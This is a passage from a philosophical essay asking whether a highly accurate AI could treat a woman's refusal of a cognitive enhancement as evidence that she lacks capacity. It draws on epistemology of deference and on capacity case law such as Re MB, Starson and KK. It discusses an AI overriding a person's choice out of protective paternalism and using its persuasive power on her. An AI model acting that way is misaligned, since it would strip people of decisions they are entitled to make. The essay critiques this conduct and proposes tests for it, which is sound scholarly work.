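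The AI should avoid the same mistake. If it concludes that Ada's thinking is poor because she denies that the enhancement would benefit her, it has judged her thinking by assuming its own conclusion. It can avoid this circularity by relying on its track record, but that record shows only that Ada is probably wrong, not that she reasoned badly.

Linda Zagzebski requires more deference than Christensen does. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief replaces my own reasons rather than adding to them. She models this on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. The 98% figure makes her view appealing, because if Ada keeps weighing her own reasons against the AI's judgment, she will sometimes reject that judgment, usually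 wrongly.

On the rival view, expert opinion is one more piece of evidence, though it may be very strong. Jennifer Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) supports this view by arguing that people who have set aside their own reasons are badly placed to notice when an expert is exploiting them. This is a serious objection in Ada's case, because she cannot check most of what the AI tells her, and her own sense that something is wrong may be one of her few protections. She can give that feeling some weight and still move most of the way towards the forecast.

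In *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010), David Enoch argues that I cannot treat my own judgment merely as one instrument among several, because I am still the one who has to decide what to believe. When Ada decides, she considers the reasons for and against the enhancement, not just the fact that she finds some of them convincing. Enoch would allow her to count what looks to her like a mistake against the person who made it, which Independence forbids. But he was writing about disagreements between equals, and in the paper's subtitle he recommends taking oneself seriously "but not Too Seriously". It would be hard to use his argument to justify ignoring an adviser that is right 99% of the time.

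On all these views, Ada has strong reason to believe the forecast if she knows the AI is both honest and that accurate. The views don't settle whether she has good reason to think it is.

### What Ada should believe if she is 80% sure of the AI

Suppose that after hearing the forecast, Ada is 80% sure that the AI is honest and accurate. If it isn't, she would fall back on her own estimate of a 30% chance that refusing harms her, in the sense of leaving her much worse off than accepting would. Her overall estimate should be:

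0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.852

So Ada should think it about 85% likely that refusing will harm her. The AI is 99% sure, but she can be less sure without making a mistake, because the AI has evidence about its own honesty and accuracy that she lacks. Even on Zagzebski's view, she need not be 99% sure, because an authority's belief replaces her reasons about the enhancement but not her reasons for doubting the authority.

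The result is lower if 80% was her trust before she heard the forecast and she may use her own opinion to judge the AI. Given her 30% estimate, she would expect an accurate AI to recommend the enhancement only about 30% of the time. If an inaccurate one would recommend it half the time, the recommendation should lower her trust to about 71%, which puts her estimate of harm at 79%. Under Independence, she could not use her 30% estimate in this way, so the dispute between Christensen and Enoch changes her estimate of harm by about six percentage points in this example.

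A conflict of interest could matter more. If an untrustworthy AI would always recommend the enhancement, perhaps because the AI's owner sells it, the same calculation leaves her with 55% trust in the AI and a 68% estimate of harm.

Even at 85%, Ada would usually do better to accept if she had to choose once and for all. Suppose the enhancement would turn out either clearly good or clearly bad for her. By the ordinary standard of maximising expected value, refusing permanently makes sense only if the bad outcome is nearly six times as bad as the good one is good.

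But she may be able to wait. Say that the enhancement is irreversible, and that a good outcome is worth 10 units to her and a bad one is worth −20. Accepting now is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5 units on average. If she waits a year, she gives up one unit of the benefit but learns from other people's experience whether the enhancement would be good for her. For simplicity, suppose she learns this for certain. She then accepts only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.85 × 9 = 7.65 units on average. Refusing today is therefore the better choice, even though she thinks the AI is probably right.

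If she is 99% sure, accepting now is worth 9.7 units and waiting only 8.9, so she should accept now. The two options are equally good when she is about 95% sure. An AI that is 99% sure and a person who is 85% sure can therefore reason equally well from the same values and reach opposite decisions.

Waiting is the better choice in this example largely because the enhancement is irreversible. If Ada could try it for a year and undo it after losing only two units, accepting now would be worth 8.2 units and would beat waiting. But she would need to be confident that she could undo it, and a treatment that changes how she thinks might also change whether she wants to go back. Waiting also has little value if she would learn nothing in the meantime or if the offer expires tomorrow.

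### What her trust could be based on

Ada can start with the AI's track record, but it would have to be long to support 99% confidence. She would need roughly 300 independent forecasts without a miss before she could be fairly confident that the AI's error rate is below 1%, because an AI that is right only 99% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting that many right in a row. The forecasts should also be similar to the one she is being asked to accept. Thousands of accurate predictions about next month would be little evidence that the AI can predict a new enhancement's effects over forty years.

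Individual lives have been hard to predict. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on several thousand American families, including thousands of facts about each child's life up to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family faced eviction. Even the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four predictors.

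In a follow-up, *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock, Clampet-Lundquist and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same long-running study to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict. They described two kinds of error: those that come from learning the wrong pattern from limited data, and those that would remain even if a model made the best possible use of its information. A superintelligent AI could greatly reduce the first kind. It could also reduce some of the second by collecting more information, but a survey of a nine-year-old can't record a car accident that happens five years later.

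Larger datasets have improved prediction somewhat. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad, Hansen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on registry data covering millions of people in Denmark. The model predicted early death and aspects of personality better than existing methods.

These findings give Ada less reason to doubt the AI than they may seem to, because the researchers were predicting how lives would turn out, while the AI is predicting how much difference one treatment would make. A surgeon can be almost certain that a patient will be better off without an inflamed appendix, yet have no idea what he will earn or whether he will be married in ten years. If the enhancement greatly benefits nearly everyone, the AI could be 99% sure that it would help Ada without being able to predict much else about her. But if the benefit depends on her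 job, her marriage and what she does with a better memory, 99% is much harder to believe, because those things are hard to predict.

AI forecasting of public events has improved quickly. In early tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters beat the bots, but the gap has since narrowed a great deal. Ada could reasonably trust an AI more because of this, especially one far beyond those bots. But the tournaments don't test her own case, because forecasters can check their answers within months and don't have to observe the same person both with and without a treatment.

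Ada should be more wary of how convincing the AI sounds. Researchers have repeatedly found that AI models can change people's minds in conversation, in some experiments more effectively than human persuaders. A superintelligent AI could probably have made a good case for a worse enhancement, so Ada's being convinced is weak evidence that the AI is right. Records that she or someone she trusts can check are much better evidence.

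Persuasion also affects what the AI can learn from a refusal. Take the earlier example of 10,000 people, 500 of whom reason faultily. If the AI's case is so persuasive that only 1% of sound reasoners and 1% of faulty ones still refuse, the refusers will be 95 sound reasoners and five faulty ones, the same 5% share of faulty reasoners as in the whole group. Refusals would be rare, but the AI could learn nothing from them about anyone's reasoning. A refusal is evidence that Ada reasoned faultily only if the AI's explanation persuades sound reasoners more often than faulty ones, so the AI would do better to give her evidence than a sales pitch.

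Ada should also trust some parts of the forecast more than others. She can check whether people who took the enhancement remember more or say they are happier. It is harder to check whether these changes made their lives better overall, because thoughtful people disagree about what makes a life go well. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) discusses the view that widespread disagreement among equals threatens experts' knowledge of the primary questions in a field, but not of secondary ones, such as what the arguments are. The AI might know every argument about what makes a life go well without having a record of getting the answer right.

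### If her trust is fully justified

Suppose none of these doubts remains. The AI has a long and relevant record, independent auditors have confirmed that it is honest, and Ada has told it everything she knows about herself. She should then be about 99% sure that refusing will leave her much worse off, at least by the AI's measure of how well a life goes. If she still says the chance is 30% and can give no reason, she is responding badly to the evidence. The AI would have found a real fault, though by asking what she believes and why, and it would still need to show that she was unable to do better.

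But Ada might believe the forecast and refuse anyway. She could be afraid, and fear strong enough to stop her from thinking about the offer might undermine her capacity to decide. She might also be calm, and refuse because she cares less than the AI does about the things the enhancement would improve, or because she wants to settle for herself what kind of mind she has, even if that means giving up a lot. A more accurate forecast would not show that either reason was mistaken, because Ada already accepts the forecast.

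## How courts and clinicians treat people who reject expert opinion

Doctors, social workers and judges have been assessing people who reject expert advice for decades. In a typical dispute, a doctor knows more than the patient about the consequences of each option, thinks the patient is choosing badly, and must also judge whether the patient has the capacity to choose. The doctor knows far less than the AI in Ada's case and is seldom 99% sure. But courts have reviewed many of these assessments and explained where they went wrong, so their rulings are useful evidence of what happens when the better-informed side in a disagreement also judges the other side's capacity.

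### When a refusal looks irrational

*Re MB* (1997), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a woman of about 23 who was 40 weeks pregnant with a baby lying feet first. Doctors put the risk to the baby at 50%. Miss MB wanted the caesarean that her obstetrician recommended and signed consent forms for it, but she was terrified of needles and kept refusing the anaesthetic. On the last evening she got onto the operating table, saw the anaesthetic mask and pushed it away. A judge authorised the operation at 9.55 p.m., and the Court of Appeal heard her appeal an hour later and dismissed it.

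The appeal judges held that a competent patient may refuse treatment for rational reasons, irrational reasons or no reason at all, even if she or her baby will die. They called a decision irrational if it defied logic or accepted moral standards so outrageously that no sensible person who had thought about it could have made it. They said that panic, indecisiveness and irrationality do not in themselves amount to incompetence, but "may be symptoms or evidence of incompetence".

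The AI could quote that last remark to support premise 3, that a harmful choice is strong evidence of faulty reasoning. But the judges in *Re MB* had much more evidence than the refusal. A psychiatrist who had seen Miss MB that evening said that in her panic she could consider nothing but the needle or mask. Her refusal also defeated her own plan to have the caesarean, since she had no objection to the surgeon's scalpel. The judges did not have to rely on their own view of whether a caesarean was wise to see that something was stopping her from deciding. She signed another consent form the next morning, and the obstetrician delivered a healthy boy.

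The year before, in a case brought by a Rochdale hospital trust, a High Court judge relied much more on the choice itself. A woman in labour said she would rather die than have another caesarean, and her obstetrician thought she was fully competent. The judge had very little time and no psychiatric evidence. He mentioned the pain and stress of labour, but concluded that a patient who could seem to accept her own death in those circumstances could not be weighing things up properly. In *Re MB*, the appeal judges questioned whether he had the evidence to overrule the obstetrician. They reviewed four caesarean cases in which the woman's capacity was disputed, and in all four the judge had found that she lacked it. Most of these were emergencies, so they may not be typical, but a judge with minutes to prevent a death is under great pressure to find incapacity.

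The Court of Appeal also noted that some of the women were pleased with the result afterwards, but it did not treat this as strictly relevant to whether they had been able to decide. An AI might likewise correctly predict that an enhanced Ada would be glad someone had overruled her. That would be a reason to think the enhancement good for her, but it would not show whether she had been able to make the decision beforehand.

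### Insight and disagreement with the doctor

Psychiatrists use "insight" to mean a patient's recognition that he is ill. Lacking it can be a real disability, because someone who cannot tell that his thinking has changed may be unable to see that information about treatment applies to him. But clinicians may also say that a patient lacks insight when he knows that his mind works unusually but does not consider this an illness, or does not want it treated. Some definitions of insight include accepting treatment, so a patient who refuses has less insight by definition. If the assessor then infers incapacity from the lack of insight, he is in effect judging the patient incapable for disagreeing with the doctor.

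Emmett (2012), in *The significance of capacity assessments for care and residence decisions*, writes that when older people with dementia want to go home from hospital, assessors find it all too easy to say that a person who is stubborn about risk lacks insight and therefore lacks capacity. She thinks they should ask instead whether the person can understand and process the risks. A skydiver who jumps knowing that the equipment may fail can still understand and process the risk.

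The Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003) concerned Scott Starson, whose doctors wanted to treat him for bipolar disorder. He had no formal training in physics but had published papers in the field, and physicists allowed him to call himself "Professor". He was in a psychiatric hospital after a court found him not criminally responsible for making death threats. He accepted that he had mental health problems but not that he had an illness. He refused medication because earlier drugs had dulled his thinking and kept him from his work. The Ontario board that reviews findings of incapacity decided that he was in "almost total" denial and was not capable of making the decision about treatment.

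Six of the nine judges rejected the board's finding. Justice Major, who wrote for them, held that a patient does not have to agree with the diagnosis, call his condition an illness or think of it as a bad thing. But if others have shown that he has a condition, he must be able to recognise that it may be affecting him. Ontario's statute also requires that a patient be able to appreciate the consequences of a decision, and he may have that ability without actually appreciating them. If he does not appreciate them, the board must therefore ask why, since the doctor may have explained things badly. Nobody at the hearing had asked Starson whether he understood that he might get worse without treatment. In Major's view, the board was so convinced that medication would be good for Starson that it disregarded clear evidence of his capacity.

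The three dissenting judges, who included the Chief Justice, thought the same record showed that Starson denied having any mental illness, not just the particular diagnosis, and that his delusions kept him from understanding information about treatment. They took the board's remarks about his situation as only an expression of sympathy. Even experienced judges with a full record disagreed about whether the board had assessed Starson's capacity or his choice.

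After Starson won his case, his psychiatrist came to fear that he might die and again assessed him as incapable. In 2005 the board agreed. The majority may still have been right in 2003, because people can lose capacity over time, but using the right to refuse treatment can seriously harm a person.

Ada's position is stronger than Starson's, because she has no illness to deny. Still, the AI might say that she lacks insight into how limited an unenhanced mind is. On the majority's approach, she would only need to be able to recognise that her limits may affect her. She can agree that she forgets things and misses connections an enhanced person would notice, but she doesn't have to see these limits as a problem that needs treatment. Starson knew his mind was unusual and preferred it that way, and Ada may likewise prefer her ordinary one.

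### The tail of welfare and the dog of capacity

In the Court of Protection's *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014), Mr Justice Peter Jackson warned assessors against judging capacity by whether a patient has accepted medical advice. This, he said, would "allow the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity". JB was a 62-year-old woman with paranoid schizophrenia whose right foot had become gangrenous. She refused an amputation in October 2013, and by the end of January the dead foot had come off by itself. Her surgeons then advised amputating part of the leg to close the wound and prevent infection. She sometimes agreed to this and sometimes refused.

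The professionals could not settle whether JB had capacity. One psychologist reached opposite conclusions in the morning and afternoon of the same day. On 4 February JB signed a consent form, and the next day a surgeon wrote of a "window of opportunity" now that she had become cooperative. On 6 February the hospital trust asked the court to declare that she lacked capacity. The judge saw a danger that doctors would treat such a patient as capable when she followed their advice and incapable when she did not.

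The doctors also changed their advice, at various times suggesting amputation above, through or below the knee. JB's psychiatrist said that rejecting the through-knee operation was evidence of incapacity, but by the time she gave evidence the trust had dropped that operation and was recommending one below the knee. JB had told another psychiatrist that if she had to have surgery, she wanted a longer leg and some hope of walking, and the new plan was closer to that. An assessor who had treated disagreement with the old plan as proof of incapacity would have counted against her a view that the surgeons later shared.

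A far better-informed AI would have to change its advice less often, so the same problem would arise less often. But JB's ability to decide did not improve when the surgeons changed their minds. If a finding of incapacity would have to change whenever the expert's recommendation does, the assessor is measuring whether the person agrees with the expert rather than whether they are able to decide.

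Jackson decided that JB had capacity. Her schizophrenia affected how she made decisions but did not stop her from making them, and he did not think her lack of insight into her mental illness prevented her from deciding about surgery. He saw playing down the risks and avoiding the subject as ordinary ways of coping with a dreadful choice, and he would not ask more of her than of people whose capacity nobody doubts. A commentary on the case by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014), warns that phrases such as "unable to fully understand" may demand too much, particularly of someone who disagrees with professionals.

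JB had also agreed to antibiotics through a drip while refusing the tube needed to deliver them, much as Miss MB had agreed to surgery but refused the anaesthetic. The courts nevertheless found that JB had capacity and Miss MB did not. The difference was in the evidence about their thinking, so an AI that knew only what each woman had refused could not have distinguished the cases. Miss MB's psychiatrist could describe a panic that shut out every other thought. JB's psychiatrist could not give a clear example of irrationality in her current thinking, and Jackson would not deduce incapacity from isolated bits of eccentric reasoning.

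### The pull towards protection

Concern for someone's safety can mislead even careful assessors. 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012) reports the case of KK, who was 82, had Parkinson's and dementia, and was paralysed on one side. She wanted to leave a nursing home and return to her rented bungalow. While living there, she had called an emergency helpline 1,097 times in about six months. Every professional involved, including an independent psychiatrist, thought she lacked the capacity to decide where to live. Emmett notes that one of the doctors was a consultant psychiatrist with 21 years of clinical experience, whose assessment the judge called conscientious and careful.

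Mr Justice Baker heard from KK herself and disagreed with all of them. He warned that professionals and judges may feel a need to protect a vulnerable adult, which he called the "protection imperative", and that this may keep them from assessing capacity objectively. He thought they might, perhaps without realising it, give too much weight to their own views about KK's physical safety and too little to her views about her emotional needs. KK knew that she would need carers four times a day and would be at greater risk alone at night. If she fell over and died on the floor, she said, "then I die on the floor". Baker took this as a sign that she had weighed the danger. He also warned judges against the opposite mistake of letting sympathy for a person's wish to go home decide whether they have capacity.

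The local authority had not told KK about all the support she could have at home. The professionals had in effect asked her to compare the nursing home with a bungalow and little help, when she should have been comparing it with a bungalow and all practicable help. An AI could easily repeat this mistake with Ada by comparing the enhancement only with the life she has now, and not with the life she could have with better software, more sleep and a good tutor. The AI should show her the best life she could have without the enhancement before it uses her refusal as evidence of anything.

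The risk was more alarming in 39 Essex Chambers' *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013). PC, a woman with a learning disability, had married NC while he was serving a 13-year sentence for serious sexual offences. She believed he was innocent and his former wives had framed him. Everyone in the case accepted that he would pose a serious risk to her if they lived together. The first judge, Mr Justice Hedley, recognised that rejecting her husband's guilt might be a "classic and all too familiar unwise decision". But he found that she could not understand or weigh the risk, and so lacked the capacity to decide whether to live with him.

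The Court of Appeal overturned this. Apart from conducting litigation, PC had capacity in all other areas of her life, and she had been capable of marrying NC when he was already in prison. To find her unable to make this one decision, a judge had to explain why her disability prevented her from making it but not others, and the evidence did not support any such explanation. The Act also requires that the disability cause the inability, so it was not enough for the inability to be "referable to" or "significantly" related to the disability. Lord Justice McFarlane accepted her lawyer's argument that there is a space between an unwise decision and one that a person lacks the capacity to make, and that autonomy operates within that space.

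The appeal judges did not think PC was right about her husband, and they treated his convictions as relevant information. Her disbelief went further than Ada's, because she rejected a fact that a criminal court had established beyond reasonable doubt, while Ada doubts a forecast. If Ada manages her money, health and work competently, the AI would likewise have to explain what makes her unable to decide about enhancement.

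English judges have since applied the *York* ruling to a person with a record of taking risks. Deka Chambers' *Risky Behaviour* (2016) describes a 20-year-old autistic woman, Z, who had made dangerous contacts online. A psychiatrist concluded that she could not assess risks to her own safety. The local authority had no up-to-date evidence and asked Mr Justice Cobb to infer that she still could not weigh information. He refused, because such an inference was hardly a foundation for a finding of incapacity. He accepted that she had probably lacked capacity about 18 months earlier, but she had since grown up a little and learned from experience. A pattern of risky choices can therefore accompany a real inability, but an assessor still has to check whether the person has that inability now.

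### What happens outside court

Judges see only the assessments that somebody challenges, so we can't learn from their rulings how often assessors make these mistakes. Hospitals decide every day whether people with dementia can choose where to live. Yet according to Emmett, the first challenge to such an assessment reached the Court of Protection only in 2012, with KK's case. She suspects that people see the question as medical and so don't challenge the doctors' answer. She had already done an ethnographic study with Marie Poole, John Bond and Julian Hughes, in which they observed assessments on hospital wards and compared them with the legal standard. They found many of the problems that Baker later found in KK's case. Emmett writes that staff often carry out these assessments quickly and do not always understand or follow the law.

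A House of Lords committee reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed the Mental Capacity Act in 2014. It reported, in a passage quoted in *From Best Interests to Better Interests*, that "prevailing cultures of risk-aversion and paternalism" obstructed the idea of unwise decisions. Bartlett, in *Re-thinking the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, reports that the great majority of the evidence to the committee supported the Act's principles. Professionals may therefore sincerely believe in the functional test and still drift towards an outcome test when a frail person insists on going home.

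Some of the errors come from ignorance of the law. In a survey of 86 emergency staff, 67% of the doctors correctly answered legal questions about consent and capacity, compared with 10% of the nurses and none of the ambulance workers. Assessors also disagree with one another. Practising psychiatrists who judged two written cases agreed with an expert only slightly more often than chance. Another study found high agreement between doctors and nurses, but assessors would also agree if they both went by the patient's choice.

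Assessors probably question capacity more often after a refusal than after an acceptance. Boyle describes this as the general practice, and the surgeon's letter about JB fits it. Researchers interviewed 159 medical inpatients and found that 50 (31%) lacked capacity. The patients' own clinicians tended not to recognise this, probably because many of the patients were going along with treatment and nobody had a reason to question their capacity. But none of this measures how much a refusal by itself raises the chance of an assessment. To measure that, researchers would have to compare patients with similar abilities and risks, some of whom accepted treatment and some of whom refused it.

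If doctors test only the people who refuse treatment, they will miss most of those who lack capacity. Suppose 310 of 1,000 inpatients lack capacity, and one in ten patients refuses treatment whether or not they have capacity. Testing only the refusers would identify 31 of the 310 and miss the other 279. Doctors can defend this on the grounds that most of the 279 are getting treatment that is good for them, while a mistaken refusal could kill someone. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to test first, but it doesn't justify holding refusers to a higher standard during the test.

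### Whether an AI would drift in the same way

All these assessors were human, so we can only infer how the evidence applies to an AI. Some of the causes might disappear. An AI could know the law perfectly, spend as long as necessary with Ada and have no fear that her family would sue. It might also lack the prejudices about age and mental illness that affect human assessors.

The protection imperative is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on haste or ignorance. KK's assessors were experienced and conscientious, and they went wrong partly because they wanted to keep her safe and were confident they knew how. An AI trained to care about people's welfare would have a similar aim and more confidence. It might also be better than a doctor at finding respectable reasons for a conclusion it already favoured. But it could also notice this tendency in itself and correct for it more reliably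 than people do.

Testers could check whether an assessor's finding on capacity depends on what the person decides, and this would be easier with an AI than with a doctor. They could give the AI a long interview in which someone discusses the enhancement intelligently, then change only the final answer from yes to no and see whether the finding changes. They could also keep the refusal and change the expert recommendation, as the surgeons did by accident in JB's case. A doctor would recognise the interview the second time, but testers could give the AI thousands of such pairs without letting it remember any.

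## Theories that let harm count towards a finding of incapacity

Some philosophers think English judges go too far in keeping harm out of the assessment of capacity. They accept that a foolish choice does not by itself prove incapacity, but they think an assessor who knows a choice is dangerous should consider the danger when judging whether the person was able to make it. If they are right, the AI might be able to count its forecast towards a finding that Ada lacks capacity without first inferring that she reasoned badly.

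### A higher standard for riskier choices

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed the best-known theory of this kind in *Deciding for Others* (1989). On their sliding scale, patients need more ability to make a choice that looks bad for them than to make one that looks good. For example, a patient needs very little ability to agree to a lumbar puncture for suspected meningitis, because the alternatives are much worse, but a great deal to refuse a simple operation for appendicitis. Roberts (2018) defends a similar account, in which a person must be able to acquire knowledge, find means to her ends, and form and revise a plan for her life, each to a degree that depends on the risk.

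The scale is meant to balance the two mistakes an assessor can make. Letting a confused patient refuse a cup of tea does her no harm, but letting her refuse the appendix operation may kill her, so it seems reasonable to be stricter about the operation. Ian Wilks compared the patient to a tightrope walker who might be skilled enough to walk with a net but not without one, even though the task is the same.

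Tom Buller objected that a task requires more ability only if it is more difficult or complex, not if it is more dangerous. Choosing between two pensions that pay almost the same can be far more complicated than making a dangerous choice. The scale also allows a patient of moderate ability to be capable of accepting an operation but incapable of refusing it, even though she would be answering the same question with the same facts. Her doctors would be bound by her consent but not by her refusal, so there would be little point in asking her.

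Mark Wicclair made a more damaging objection in 1991. If assessors raise the standard whenever they think a choice is bad enough to justify interfering, every patient they want to overrule will count as incapable. By definition, then, nobody would ever overrule a capable patient for her own good. Brock admitted the objection's force but denied that it applied to the sliding scale. He replied that assessors should look at how well the patient's understanding and reasoning lead to a decision that serves her own aims and values.

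Brock's reply works only if a patient can pass the test and still make the dangerous choice. An assessor could ensure this by setting the standard for refusing the operation before he meets the patient, at a level that some people who refuse would reach. If he raises the standard each time someone reaches it, Wicclair is right.

English judges used to endorse a scale of this sort. Lord Donaldson said in *Re T* (1992) that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required", and the Court of Appeal repeated the idea in *Re MB*. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 does not mention it, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *JB* limits how finely anyone must analyse even grave consequences. So English law probably now requires more careful assessment when a decision is grave, but not greater ability to make it.

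In Ada's case, the result depends on whose estimate of the risk the assessor uses. An ordinary doctor might think it riskier to accept a new and perhaps irreversible change to the brain than to refuse one, and so set a higher standard if Ada said yes, whereas the AI would set a higher standard if she said no. Buchanan and Brock rely on other people's assessment of the risks, and the AI's is presumably the most accurate.

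Even so, once the AI is nearly certain, more certainty makes little difference. If it measures risk by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, the risk nearly doubles as its confidence rises from 50% to 99%, but grows by less than 1% from 99% to 99.9%. Unlike the probability, the size of the loss has no upper limit. If the AI thought the enhancement would give Ada centuries of happy life, and the required ability kept rising with the loss, no human being would count as capable of refusing, and Wicclair's objection would succeed. A defender of the scale could avoid this by capping the required ability at a level ordinary capable adults can reach, but once the cap was reached, a forecast of a larger loss would not raise the requirement.

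*Against Over-Protectionism* (2022) defends a more modest view, on which riskier decisions require clearer evidence of capacity but not stricter criteria. This can be put as a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a person lacks capacity, L the loss if an assessor lets an incapable person's harmful choice stand, and M the wrong of overriding a capable person. Overriding is better on average when:

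p > M ÷ (L + M)

If L and M are equal, the assessor should override only when incapacity is more likely than not, which is also the standard of proof in English law. If L is nine times M, a 10% chance of incapacity is enough to override. English law does not allow this, but the assessor could use the calculation to decide how long to keep checking.

An AI that can inspect Ada's reasoning directly could soon make p so small that even a large L would give it no reason to override her.

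### The case of C

C was 50 when her case reached the Court of Protection in November 2015. She had survived breast cancer but had money troubles and difficulties with other people, and she felt that life had nothing attractive left to offer. She had taken an overdose of paracetamol, which damaged her kidneys. Dialysis would probably save her life, but there was an appreciable and growing chance she would need it permanently. Without dialysis, she would almost certainly die.

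C refused treatment. On 29 September her father and a friend spent an hour helping her go over her condition and chances, and she agreed to treatment, but she later refused again. "I know they need to save lives," she said of her doctors. "But I've chosen a different route."

Two psychiatrists who examined her for the hospital concluded that she lacked capacity. The hospital accepted that she could understand and retain the information and communicate her decision, so the dispute was about whether she could use or weigh that information. One psychiatrist described her thinking as rigid, black and white, and catastrophic. She insisted, for instance, that she would need dialysis forever and would never live independently again. An independent expert thought she had capacity, but his report had serious shortcomings and the judge gave it very little weight. Her two elder daughters also thought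 she had capacity, and a close relative told the court that the decision was entirely in keeping with her unusual values and personality.

Mr Justice MacDonald ruled that the hospital had not proved its case. The medical records showed that C's doctors had not always given her good news about her chances, so her gloomier statements were not simply a refusal to listen. She had acknowledged that she might recover, and had weighed that against the discomfort of treatment, the fear of lifelong illness and disability, and the prospect of growing old with fewer possessions and without her "sparkle". The judge accepted that these reasons would alarm or horrify many people, but he did not regard that as evidence of incapacity.

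He also held, in a passage reproduced in 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), that someone who can use and weigh information may choose to give it no weight. Even if C had been unable to weigh her prognosis, he would have found it hard to say whether the cause was a disorder or a stubborn, strong-willed character. He called the case finely balanced and said her doctors could keep trying to persuade her. C died on 28 November, two days before the court released its full judgment.

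Ada could rely on the same principle. If she understands the AI's forecast and gives it no weight because it concerns things she doesn't care about, an English court would have no reason to find her unable to weigh it.

### Harm as part of the explanation

Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young (2022), in *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*, think the harm C faced should have counted. They use "capacity" for a person's abilities and "competence" for having enough of them to make a decision. In their view, an assessor often cannot tell whether someone has enough ability without considering what her choice will do to her.

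For the reason Wicclair gave, they reject the idea that harm constitutes incompetence, which would make choosing badly part of what the word means. They also follow Buller in denying that a decision needs more ability just because it is riskier. They accept that a harmful choice can indicate incompetence and so give doctors a reason to investigate, but they think harm should also affect the conclusion. On their theory, if someone makes a severely harmful choice when a reasonable alternative was available, the assessor looks for an unusual thought process that caused it. If there is one, the harm helps to show that the person's abilities were not good enough for this decision.

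In their main argument, Pickering and his colleagues compare C with the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who has said that Asperger's syndrome helps her to see things in black and white. Thunberg also thinks in terms of catastrophe and has organised her life around preventing one, but no sensible person would call her incompetent to make that decision. If C thought in the same way and was incompetent, the difference cannot lie in the style of thinking. Pickering and his colleagues attribute it to the harm that C's thinking led to.

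The comparison shows that an unusual style of thinking is not enough for incompetence, but not that harm is the missing element, because C and Thunberg might have differed in other ways. An assessor could ask whether each changed her mind when the evidence changed, or could explain the case for the other side. C did change her mind once, after an hour's conversation, so she may have been less rigid than the psychiatrists thought. The argument also assumes that C was incompetent, which is what the court had to decide.

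Pickering and his colleagues suggest that MacDonald himself took harm into account, because he found C's refusal easier to understand once he saw how uncertain her prognosis had sounded. But what doctors tell a patient affects whether her beliefs are reasonable. If they had wrongly told C that dialysis was hopeless, her refusal would have been easy to understand, even though it was disastrous. The judge could therefore consider what she had heard without measuring how much her choice would harm her.

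The theory can also lead an assessor to opposite findings about the same reasoning. Two patients might each dismiss a treatment in the same rigid, catastrophic way, when one treatment would have worked and the other, unknown to everybody, was useless. If the assessor counts actual harm, only the patient who dismissed the effective treatment can be incompetent. Among patients whose thinking is unusual, then, the outcome can decide who passes. The assessor still isn't judging only what people decide, because a patient with no unusual thought process would pass whatever she chose.

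If the assessor counts apparent harm instead, both patients may be found to lack capacity, and one of them would then lose the right to refuse a useless treatment. A far better-informed assessor would make fewer mistakes of this kind. It would still need to know what harm is, and Schantz and Fox, in *The Nature of Harm*, object that philosophers have not settled this after fifty years of debate. Their objection is stronger in Ada's case than in C's, because she risks missing an improvement rather than dying early.

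Even if the AI is certain that refusing would harm Ada severely, it would still have to find an unusual thought process that caused her to refuse. Being more certain of the harm would not help it find one.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

The AI's most promising candidate is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had. If the students had chosen by taste alone, far more should have wanted to trade.

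Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), with cognitive enhancement as their main example. Someone who thinks it would be bad overall to raise human intelligence is asked whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she seems to believe that intelligence is already at or near the best possible level, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Unless she can explain why neither change would be an improvement, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

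The AI could likewise ask Ada whether she would like a slightly worse memory. She would presumably say no, but she could explain why she wants no change in either direction. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and burdens of a change may be good reasons to avoid it, even when the new state would be better. For example, someone who lives in Leeds may decline to move north or south because she has friends there and moving is expensive, even if she doesn't believe that Leeds has the best possible latitude.

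Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to deal with some of these explanations. In their scenario, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and people take a permanent enhancement that exactly cancels it out. Years later the poison starts to disappear. If they do nothing, they will gradually become more intelligent than they have ever been. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this, so people cannot be objecting to the higher level of intelligence itself.

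If Ada would also let the poison disappear, the AI would learn that she doesn't object to having a better mind as such, but not that her refusal was biased. She may care about how the change happens, and accept a recovery that follows an emergency while declining a treatment she doesn't need. She may also think the risk of the enhancement was worth taking to avoid brain damage but is not worth taking for an improvement.

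A deeper reply comes from Jacob Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), which argues that what people call status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. It draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something more valuable. A father who would not exchange his daughter for a cleverer child isn't mistaken about the value of cleverness. Ada may feel something similar about her own mind.

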